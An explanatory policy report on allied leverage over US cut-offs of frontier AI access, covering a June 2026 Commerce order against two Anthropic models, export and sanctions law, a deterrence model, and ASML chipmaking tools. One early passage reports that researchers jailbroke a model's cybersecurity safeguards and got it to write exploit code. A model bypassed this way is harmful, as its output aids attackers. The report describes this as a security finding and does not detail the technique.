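# Can allies that depend on American AI deter Washington from cutting off their access?

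## How Washington can cut off access, and what happened in June 2026

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, come mainly from a few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments and companies in US-allied countries use these models to write software, do research and defend computer networks, and many also rely on American suppliers for the chips and data centres behind the models. Their access, meaning the ability to use a frontier model or buy the chips that run it, depends on US law as well as on contracts, because US authorities can forbid suppliers to serve them.

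For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off almost all foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order raised the question of whether allies could deter Washington from doing this again. They might threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, forbid companies to obey US orders, close their markets to American firms or turn to other suppliers. How effective these threats would be depends on how a cut-off works and what Washington wants from it.

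### What allies depend on

Most users send prompts to a frontier model over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and the developer's servers send back answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on those servers. A developer can therefore cut off a foreign customer almost at once, leaving the customer without a working model. But anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model can keep running it without the developer's permission.

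Some customers may not know how much they depend on a given model. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to search their coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents for hidden calls to the two models.

An ally has more time if Washington cuts off chips. Processors already in its data centres keep running after Washington refuses the next export licence, so a chip ban mostly stops the ally from adding or replacing them. Cloud services, through which customers rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, fall somewhere in between. The machines may be on allied soil, but an American company operates them and has to obey American orders. The same three companies also resell Anthropic's models, so one order can cut off several services.

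### The legal routes to a cut-off

Export licensing is the main way Washington can cut off access. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the goods, software and technology that companies may send abroad. BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can also write privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that BIS has fairly regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips,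 received one in 2025, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer.

The regulations also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the release counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

US export controls also apply to some goods made abroad, which makes them extraterritorial, meaning that they bind companies or goods outside US territory. A foreign-made product can need a US licence under either of two rules. The *de minimis* rule applies when controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, which is 25 per cent for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones, with no minimum for certain sensitive items. The foreign direct product rule has no content threshold and depends on how the product was made. It can cover a product with no American parts if the manufacturer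 used specified US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them.

That second test matters most for AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones with American tools, so Commerce can demand a licence for a chip shipped from Taiwan to a third country. Commerce used the rule in 2020 to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from foreign chipmakers. Each version of the rule names the products, destinations or buyers it covers, and Commerce would have to widen it before it could use it against an ally. But an ally that replaces an American chip supplier with a foreign one may still be subject to American licensing.

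The other route is sanctions. After the president declares a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces the bans. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that this power suits AI models even less well than export law does. Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, which arguably include a model's outputs, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

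### From release to withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement.

A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Officials in Washington and the UK's AI Security Institute had seen the model beforehand, and the institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards.

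By Friday 12 June the US government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and had used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

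The two sides disagree about the hours that followed. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays Politico's account of tense calls between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior officials including the treasury and commerce secretaries. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

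The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Bloomberg obtained a copy and quoted it in a report reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under the regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. Lutnick made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", as Reuters reported in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

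Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, Americans included. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, so allies lost only the most capable models while the shutdown lasted.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to him on 18 June. Their questions, in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), covered points that Commerce had apparently not explained: the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, the reason for singling out one developer, the criteria for lifting the order, and who would decide.

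On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place everywhere, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

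Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick cited two powers. The 2018 Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

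Much of the argument was about whether using a model is an export at all. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, pointed to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the cloud industry had based its practice. All three treated remote use of software as outside export control so long as no technology or source code changes hands. The House had also passed a bill in January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that someone who types a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

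One possible reply for Commerce was that access may in time give away the technology itself, because foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own systems on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay's answer is that BIS does not treat the release of compiled software as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein saw more merit in another theory, that instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled "technology" when a model produces them. He thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

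The breadth of the order was harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers named countries of concern, but Lutnick used it to restrict users in every country. Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave some factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The weak legal case for the order should give allies little comfort,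 because Anthropic obeyed within hours and never challenged the order in court.

### Why Commerce lifted the order

The best-documented explanation is that Anthropic gave the government what it wanted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" and mentioned a commitment to work on standards for releases. In September, Axios'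 *Lutnick* (2026) quoted him as saying, "They've done what we asked."

The technical fix may have mattered less than the commitments. Anthropic, which had a stake in the outcome, found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order kept very little from an adversary, and the new classifier removed very little danger.

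Another explanation fits the dates equally well. On 12 June an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Commerce may have finished that work, or decided that it had done enough.

Both Anthropic and the government had commercial reasons to end the ban quickly. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Rozenshtein thought the government feared that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. That fear comes closest, in the June case, to pressure that allies could use, since foreign customers who doubt their supply may look for other suppliers.

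There is less evidence that allied protest led to the order's withdrawal. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, wrote that the order had angered Europeans, and Axios reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber defences had suffered, but neither linked these reactions to the withdrawal. American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Glasswing's international partners four days later, which suggests that allies were not the first concern. Public statements cannot rule out that a private call from London or Tokyo hastened the order's end. The episode also does not show how Washington would respond to retaliation, because the order ended before a slow response such as an EU trade measure could have taken effect.

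### Three kinds of restriction

The reason an ally loses access determines what a threat could change. Commerce justified the June order as a security measure to keep a capability away from Chinese and Russian intelligence, and allies lost access because the order covered all foreigners. Retaliation would have made such an order more harmful to the United States without making the model any safer. Better safeguards or a reliable way to vet users would have addressed the stated concern directly.

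Some observers think the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. If these observers are right, allies were again not party to the dispute and could not have ended it by making concessions.

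Washington could instead withhold access from a particular ally to change its conduct, for instance on trade or defence spending, and restore access in return for a concession. It has used sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court for a similar purpose. A counter-threat has the best chance of working in this case, because Washington would weigh the concession it hoped to win against what it could lose by demanding it. The June order contained no demand on any ally, but it showed that Commerce can stop a model within hours and then readmit users from a list that the secretary may edit at will. Commerce could use the same procedure to exclude one country.

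Developers also restrict their own models. Anthropic chose to confine Mythos 5 to selected partners before Commerce intervened, and OpenAI kept unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Where Washington has given no order, threatening it has no obvious purpose, and an ally would do better to negotiate with the company. However, a company may restrict access at the government's request, as OpenAI did in late June when it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials.

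### Access in December 2026

The visible restrictions on access are now the developers' own. Fable 5.2, the current public version of Anthropic's strongest model, has safeguards that block or weaken its help in risky areas. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, but Anthropic restricts it to vetted organisations in cyber defence and the life sciences, which must apply through verification programmes (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Such schemes have included foreign organisations. Anthropic had earlier extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. On 30 November it also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

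Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the June directive as revoked on 30 June. But "is informed" letters are confidential, so a public register can't reliably show whether Commerce has sent others.

A second order might also hurt the United States less than the first. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. During the shutdown, the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer interpreted as a step towards compliance. If Anthropic can now identify users' nationalities, Commerce could cut off all foreigners, or only the citizens of one country, without cutting off Americans.

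## What makes a weaker ally's threat believable

If Commerce can now exclude one country without cutting off Americans, such an order would do the United States little harm beyond lost sales. Any greater harm would have to come from the ally's response. Until the order comes, the ally can only threaten to respond, and Washington has reason to care only if the threat is credible, meaning that Washington believes the ally will carry it out if ignored.

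Allies struggle to meet that standard because retaliation usually hurts the country that retaliates. A government that stops exports of chipmaking machines gives up the sales. It may lose more if Washington retaliates in turn, either in the same field or in another such as defence or energy. American officials can work out these losses as easily as the ally can.

### Deterrence and compellence

The theory of credible threats grew out of the United States' need, after 1945, to convince others that it would go to war for distant interests. *Introduction* (Reiter 2025), a chapter on tied hands and credibility, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the idea, drawn from game theory, that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands so that it can hardly back out. The small American garrison in West Berlin is a standard example. It could not have stopped a Soviet army,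 but an attack that killed American soldiers would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence, a threat meant to prevent an act, from compellence, a threat meant to get an act reversed. He thought compellence was usually harder. A government that withdraws an order under pressure gives way in public, where its next opponent will notice, whereas a government that gives in to a deterrent threat only has to do nothing and can deny that it ever planned to act.

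The June order took effect within hours, so an ally that had not already announced its response could only have tried compellence, pressing Washington to reverse the order. To deter such an order, an ally needs a standing policy that officials in Washington know about before they draft the order.

The ally also has to promise not to carry out its threat if Washington maintains its access to American AI. If Washington expects European governments to penalise American technology companies either way, the threat gives it no reason to maintain Europe's access.

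### Unequal dependence

Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) why a small country is usually in the weaker position. Its trade with a large country may be a tenth of its total trade but only a hundredth of the large country's. The large country would lose little by interrupting that trade, so it can threaten to do so to extract concessions.

Total trade can hide dependence on a single product or service. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks such as finance and the internet run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut others off. An ally with a small economy may control such a hub. But Mertens, in *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, cites Farrell and Newman for a "rich-get-richer" effect that tends to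 place hubs in large economies. The United States has authority over leading AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers, while most allies control at most one important input.

Threats between friendly countries can also work with less pressure. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares two American-backed campaigns of the early 1990s. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, yet it did not withdraw from Kuwait until a military coalition forced it out. The United States put much milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees to stop new settlement building in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and his successor agreed to a freeze.

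Drezner's explanation is that governments look ahead to future disputes. A country that gives in to an adversary weakens itself for the next confrontation, so it holds out even when doing so hurts it badly. It expects fewer confrontations with an ally, so it is more willing to concede. For the same reason, a country will readily threaten an adversary but will threaten an ally only when the ally has much more to lose. Allies therefore face fewer threats but concede more when threatened.

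If Washington cut off an ally's access to AI, it would lose some revenue, while the ally would lose tools that its companies and security services use every day. This kind of imbalance in losses makes coercion between allies work. An ally threatening Washington rarely has such an imbalance in its favor, and Drezner's model predicts that it will not even try. The prediction could change if Washington cut allies off repeatedly, because governments that expected further cut-offs would have stronger reasons to resist and to make threats of their own.

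### Two conditions

Two inequalities show what an ally's threat has to achieve. The first describes Washington's decision:

p × C > B

B is what the United States gains by restricting access, C is the harm the ally's retaliation would do to the United States, and p is Washington's estimate of the chance that the ally will retaliate. The threat deters Washington when the expected harm, p × C, is greater than B.

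The second describes the ally's decision once Washington has gone ahead:

qV + F > K + rR

The ally carries out its threat only if the left side is larger than the right. The left side contains its reasons to retaliate. V is the value of access, q is the chance that retaliation restores it, and F is the value of keeping its word, both with its own voters and with governments that may threaten it later. The right side contains its reasons to hold back. K is the direct cost of the measure to the ally, r is the chance of counter-retaliation, and R is the damage counter-retaliation would do.

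Washington estimates p by working through the second inequality from the ally's point of view. If it knew every quantity exactly, p would be either one or zero. But it has to guess how much the ally values access or its reputation, so p lies in between.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the United States gains 10 by restricting access (B = 10). Access is worth 50 to the ally (V = 50), keeping its word is worth 5 (F = 5), and the ally would lose 30 from counter-retaliation (R = 30).

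The ally could stop all exports of chipmaking tools to the United States. The Americans would lose 40 and the ally 15. The ally sees a 30 per cent chance of regaining access and a 50 per cent chance of counter-retaliation. It could instead take a small measure, such as excluding American companies from some public contracts. The Americans would then lose 8 and the ally 3, with a 20 per cent chance of regaining access and a 20 per cent chance of counter-retaliation.

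| Measure | Cost to the US (C) | Ally's expected gain (qV + F) | Ally's expected cost (K + rR) | Would the ally do it? | Would it deter if certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tool embargo | 40 | 20 | 30 | No | Yes |
| Small measure, one ally | 8 | 15 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Small measure, two allies | 16 | 15 each | 9 each | Yes | Yes |

The embargo would hurt Washington enough to deter it, but the threat is hard to believe because Washington can see that the ally would lose by imposing it. Washington has good reason to believe that the ally would take the small measure, but that would harm Washington less than the restriction benefits it. If two allies take the small measure together, the harm rises to 16, which is enough to deter Washington if it thinks the chance that they will act is above 62.5 per cent.

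Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these results. The embargo becomes worthwhile for the ally if its chance of restoring access rises above 50 per cent, or if the risk of counter-retaliation falls below about 17 per cent. Because the embargo would be so costly, even modest doubt about the ally's intentions can deter Washington, and any p above 25 per cent is enough. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the ally's leaders are optimists who put their prospects of success at 60 per cent. Such leaders would expect to gain 35 at a cost of 30, so they would impose the embargo. Washington's expected cost is then 12 against a gain of 10, so it should not cut off access.

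### Security and bargaining

The gain B depends heavily on why Washington wants to restrict access. When it withholds a model to win a concession on trade or defence spending, B is roughly the value of the concession multiplied by the chance that the ally makes it. The ally can reduce B by convincing Washington that it will not concede. If that halves B to 5, even a small measure by one ally could deter Washington, again provided that Washington thinks the ally is more than 62.5 per cent likely to carry it out.

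The ally has no such influence when the restriction is for security. If American officials believe open access would hand a dangerous capability to Chinese intelligence, they may put B at 50. At that level, a tool embargo would not deter them even if they were certain it would follow. The ally cannot make the capability less dangerous by what it says about its willingness to concede.

When B is high, retaliation is less likely to restore access, so the ally is also less likely to follow through. If q for the small measure falls from 20 to 5 per cent, the ally's expected gain drops from 15 to 7.5, below its cost of 9. The same threat that Washington believed in a trade dispute would then be a bluff. Better safeguards and user vetting would still lower B.

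Allies may not know which case they are in, because Washington can describe a bargaining move as a security measure.

### Why a chokepoint is not enough

Governments that worry about dependence often hope to gain influence from a chokepoint, a supplier or input that others need and cannot replace in time. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan sets out three conditions for such influence, drawing on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about export controls on ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The leading power must have no easy substitute. Cutting off the input must harm the leading power more than the smaller country. And the smaller country must be able to withstand escalation, in the same field or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute lasts.

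The lack of a substitute keeps C high. It also raises q, because Washington has more reason to restore access if it cannot buy the product elsewhere. Both effects fade as American companies find or build alternatives, so a chokepoint may give an ally substantial influence for two years but little after ten.

Dylan compares C directly with K, which neither inequality does. In the worked example, the embargo costs the United States 40 and the ally only 15, but the ally still would not impose it. The comparison is more useful in a long dispute, where the side losing less can hold out longer.

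The term rR reflects the ally's ability to withstand escalation, and it is the reason the embargo fails. Without any risk of counter-retaliation, the ally would go ahead, because its expected gain of 20 would exceed its cost of 15. Dylan doubts that many countries can withstand escalation, because the United States can extend the dispute to networks such as finance and security. ASML's machines also depend on American components and software.

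An ally could meet all three conditions and still fail to deter Washington, because none of them covers what Washington gains from the restriction. A large enough gain outweighs the loss of even an irreplaceable supplier.

### What past sanction threats achieved

The best evidence on economic threats comes from *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014). Its dataset, TIES, contains 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. Of these, 567 never went beyond a threat. Earlier research relied on a collection that left such cases out, and so missed the threats that worked without sanctions.

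The success rate depends on what counts as success. The target gave in partly or completely in 384 cases, which is 27 per cent of the total, or 37.5 per cent of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises the number to 576 and the two rates to 41 and 56 per cent, but a settlement usually means that the sender made concessions too.

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, predicted that most successes would come at the threat stage, because a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede early. The data only partly support him. Of the 576 successes, 262 (45 per cent) came before the sender imposed anything. But threats did have a somewhat higher success rate, with about 46 per cent of threat-only cases succeeding, against 37 per cent of those in which the sender imposed sanctions.

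Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the same data to study what makes a threat work. Among 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, the expected cost to the target mattered most. They graded it as minor, major or severe, and each step up multiplied the odds of success almost sixfold. The odds also roughly doubled with each step on a three-point scale of how committed the sender had been in past sanctions disputes. The result on cost fits the role of C in the inequalities, and the result on past commitment fits the role of p. Most allies have little record of retaliating against the United States, which puts them at a disadvantage.

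Their findings on alliances are less clear. Between direct allies, threats worked better than imposed sanctions, perhaps because allied governments know each other well enough to judge who is serious. That familiarity also makes it harder for an ally to bluff. However, threats between allies were not significantly more likely to succeed than threats between other countries. Walentek and colleagues cite earlier research that found sanctions succeeded less often in security disputes, but their own tests of threats found no statistically significant difference.

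Weaker countries challenge the United States fairly often. The United States was the target in 103 of the original cases, more than any other country. Mertens counted each member of a coalition separately and found 494 episodes in which the sender's side had a smaller economy than its target. The United States was the target in 161 of them.

He also estimated how often targets hit back within a year, which is the closest available measure of r. The chance was about 1 per cent when the sender's economy was more than a hundred times larger than the target's, and 12.2 per cent when the sender's economy was less than a third of the target's size. When an international organisation supported the weaker sender, the chance was only 1.7 per cent.

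At a 12.2 per cent risk of retaliation, the tool embargo in the worked example would be credible, because the ally's expected cost would fall to 18.7, just under its expected gain of 20. In practice, the risk is probably higher. The average threat in the dataset carried only a minor cost for the target, and a tool embargo would provoke a stronger reaction. The Dutch and South Korean economies are also each much smaller than a third of the American economy. Mertens counted only economic sanctions, so his figures would not include a cut in military support made in retaliation. States that expected severe retaliation may also have chosen not to act, although his statistical model tries to correct for this.

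In one of Mertens's cases, a modest threat succeeded. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions over American rules on labelling the origin of meat. The US economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined. Washington did not retaliate, and American officials argued at home that the US had to repeal the rules to comply with WTO law and avoid the sanctions. An ally would find it harder to get WTO authorisation today, because the United States has blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body since 2019.

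The evidence on whether allies should act together is mixed. Using a strict definition of success, Morgan and colleagues found that multilateral sanctions succeeded in 51 per cent of cases, against 31 per cent for unilateral ones. But Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* reported that repeated tests of earlier data had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Coalitions may take on harder disputes, and their members may drop out as costs rise.

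All these figures stop in 2005, and they are better evidence about compellence than about deterrence. Morgan and colleagues did not count a general standing threat, such as a law against sponsoring terrorism, until a particular country triggered it, so one that deterred everyone would never enter the data. Nobody knows how often fear of an ally's response has led Washington to drop a restriction before announcing it.

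### Ways to commit in advance

An ally can try to raise p before a dispute begins. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that they are serious. They can tie their hands, for instance with a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by spending money at the outset, for instance to mobilise troops. A leader who ties their hands loses nothing if the threat works, while sunk costs are gone whatever happens. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later partly recover.

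**Automatic triggers.** A parliament could pass a law that requires ministers to retaliate if Washington cuts off access. The United States has long used conditional laws of this kind, with annual reviews of whether other countries are spreading nuclear weapons or trafficking drugs. Such a law works only if Washington doubts that the parliament would repeal or suspend it once retaliation began to hurt its own country. The law could also require retaliation when it isn't warranted. A tool embargo triggered on 12 June would have punished the United States for an order that singled out no ally and lasted eighteen days. A safer law would apply only after a cutoff had lasted a set period, or only when Washington had targeted the country itself, and would end the retaliation once access returned.

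A government can make its threat more believable by delegating the decision to a body that would lose less by carrying it out. A Dutch minister has to think about ASML's sales and jobs in the Netherlands, while an EU institution can spread the loss across the bloc. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's 2023 regulation on retaliation against economic pressure, gives Brussels part of this role. But Washington can still pressure national governments one by one if they keep a vote on the final decision.

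**Public pledges.** A leader who promises retaliation in public raises F, because breaking the promise would be embarrassing. In the worked example, F would have to rise from 5 to more than 15 before the tool embargo became believable, which is a large increase to expect from embarrassment. Walentek and colleagues found no significant link between how democratic a country was and whether its threats succeeded, although breaking their word supposedly hurts democratic leaders more. A public threat can also backfire by making it more humiliating for Washington to give way. Walentek and colleagues mention research in which private messages between diplomats were more convincing to a target than public statements.

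**Graduated steps.** An ally can begin with a measure that Washington already finds credible and announce what will follow. If it added a second small measure as costly as the first, the cost to the United States would reach 16 and the ally's own direct cost 6. If the chance of success stayed the same, the ally would be willing to take both steps as long as the risk of counter-retaliation was below 30 per cent. It could then deter Washington on its own, which otherwise takes two allies. The drawback is that each pause between steps gives American companies time to find other suppliers and Washington time to threaten something worse.

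Spending on alternatives in advance can make an ally's threat more or less believable. An ally that builds its own data centres or prepares to run open-weight models sinks money into them, part of which it recovers if a cut-off comes. It also has less to fear from counter-retaliation, so R falls. But access to American models is then worth less to it, so V falls too and it has less reason to fight for access. If V fell from 50 to 20 and nothing else changed, the ally could expect to gain 9 and lose 9 from the small measure, and Washington could no longer be sure the ally would carry it out. If R also fell from 30 to 20, the expected loss would drop to 7 and the threat would be believable again.

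Allies can also commit through an international organisation. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes institutions as a way to create commitments and send costly signals, and Mertens's figures suggest that institutional backing makes counter-retaliation less likely. A joint commitment would also address each ally's temptation to rely on the others. If three allies could each take the small measure and two were enough to deter, each would prefer to leave it to the other two. Washington could encourage this by offering whichever ally stayed out a place on an approved list like Lutnick's.

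## Withholding chipmaking machines: what it would cost each side

The worked example used invented costs for the tool embargo. The real costs depend mostly on ASML, whose machines print the circuits on all advanced AI chips. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, the United States would eventually get fewer new chips. But the shortage would take a year or more to develop, companies in Taiwan and South Korea would miss out on the most machines, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts that ASML needs.

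### What the machines do

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer it coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it and etches the pattern into the material below. ASML makes the machines that project the pattern, a step called lithography. The Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report* uses to explain its products, gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

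CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the width of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the lenses or mirrors gather and focus it. The factor k₁ covers other improvements to the optics and the process.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more. The best of them keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, with an aperture of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest "High-NA" models. If k₁ is 0.3, the smallest feature is about 43 nanometres wide for DUV, 12 for standard EUV and 7 for High-NA. Chipmakers can make finer patterns with DUV by exposing a layer several times, but this raises costs and the risk of error. Advanced factories use EUV for the most intricate layers and DUV for most of the others, so they need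 both.

Canon and Nikon compete with ASML in DUV, but only ASML makes EUV machines. A rival would have to reproduce ASML's supply chain as well as its designs. The German company Zeiss supplies all the optics under an exclusive arrangement, and ASML warns investors that it could not stay in business without them. The Centre for European Reform (2024) counts about 5,000 direct suppliers, many of them making custom parts that ASML could not realistically buy elsewhere. ASML's latest EUV light source builds on 25 years of engineering, so an American competitor is very unlikely to appear during a dispute over access to AI.

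### Who buys them

ASML sold 48 EUV and 279 DUV machines in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Its total sales were €32.7 billion, including €8.2 billion for servicing and upgrading machines. The EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each (ASML, 2025). The regional figures below combine data from the company's annual report and its *Tax Report 2025*.

| Region | Sales in 2025 (€ billion) | Share of total |
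|---|---|---|
| China | 9.5 | 29% |
| Taiwan | 8.3 | 25% |
| South Korea | 8.2 | 25% |
| United States | 4.1 | 13% |
| Rest of Asia | 2.1 | 6% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 0.5 | 2% |

Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so the machines go mainly to five companies. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and the American company Micron make the fast memory that AI processors need. Intel, also American, makes its own processors. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that Intel uses High-NA machines, the newest EUV model, in volume production, while TSMC is still working on it.

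The Netherlands could stop deliveries of chipmaking machines to the United States alone. Intel, Micron's American plants and TSMC's Arizona factory would lose deliveries, but the production lines in Taiwan that make most of Nvidia's processors would keep expanding. To slow American AI substantially, the Netherlands would also have to withhold machines from Taiwan and South Korea, although neither had any part in Washington's decision and both could themselves lose access to American models.

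The wider order would also cost ASML far more. Its sales to the United States, Taiwan and South Korea came to about €20.6 billion in 2025. At its average gross margin of 52.8 per cent, losing those sales for a year would remove €10.9 billion of gross profit, almost as much as its operating profit of €11.3 billion. An order covering only the United States would remove about €2.2 billion of gross profit. Customers might also want refunds. At the end of 2025 ASML owed them €19.4 billion in goods and services, mostly already paid for, and held €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments.

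### What would stop, and when

AI models would keep running, because the chips already in data centres need nothing from ASML. Factories would also finish the wafers they had started, which can take up to six months.

**Within days**, chipmakers could lose remote support and visits from Dutch specialists. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff, who work around the clock to keep machines running. A Dutch order might not reach all of them, because many live near the factories, in places such as Arizona and Taiwan, and work for local employers that have to obey local law. Customers also rent some ASML software for fixed periods and could have trouble using it without the company's support.

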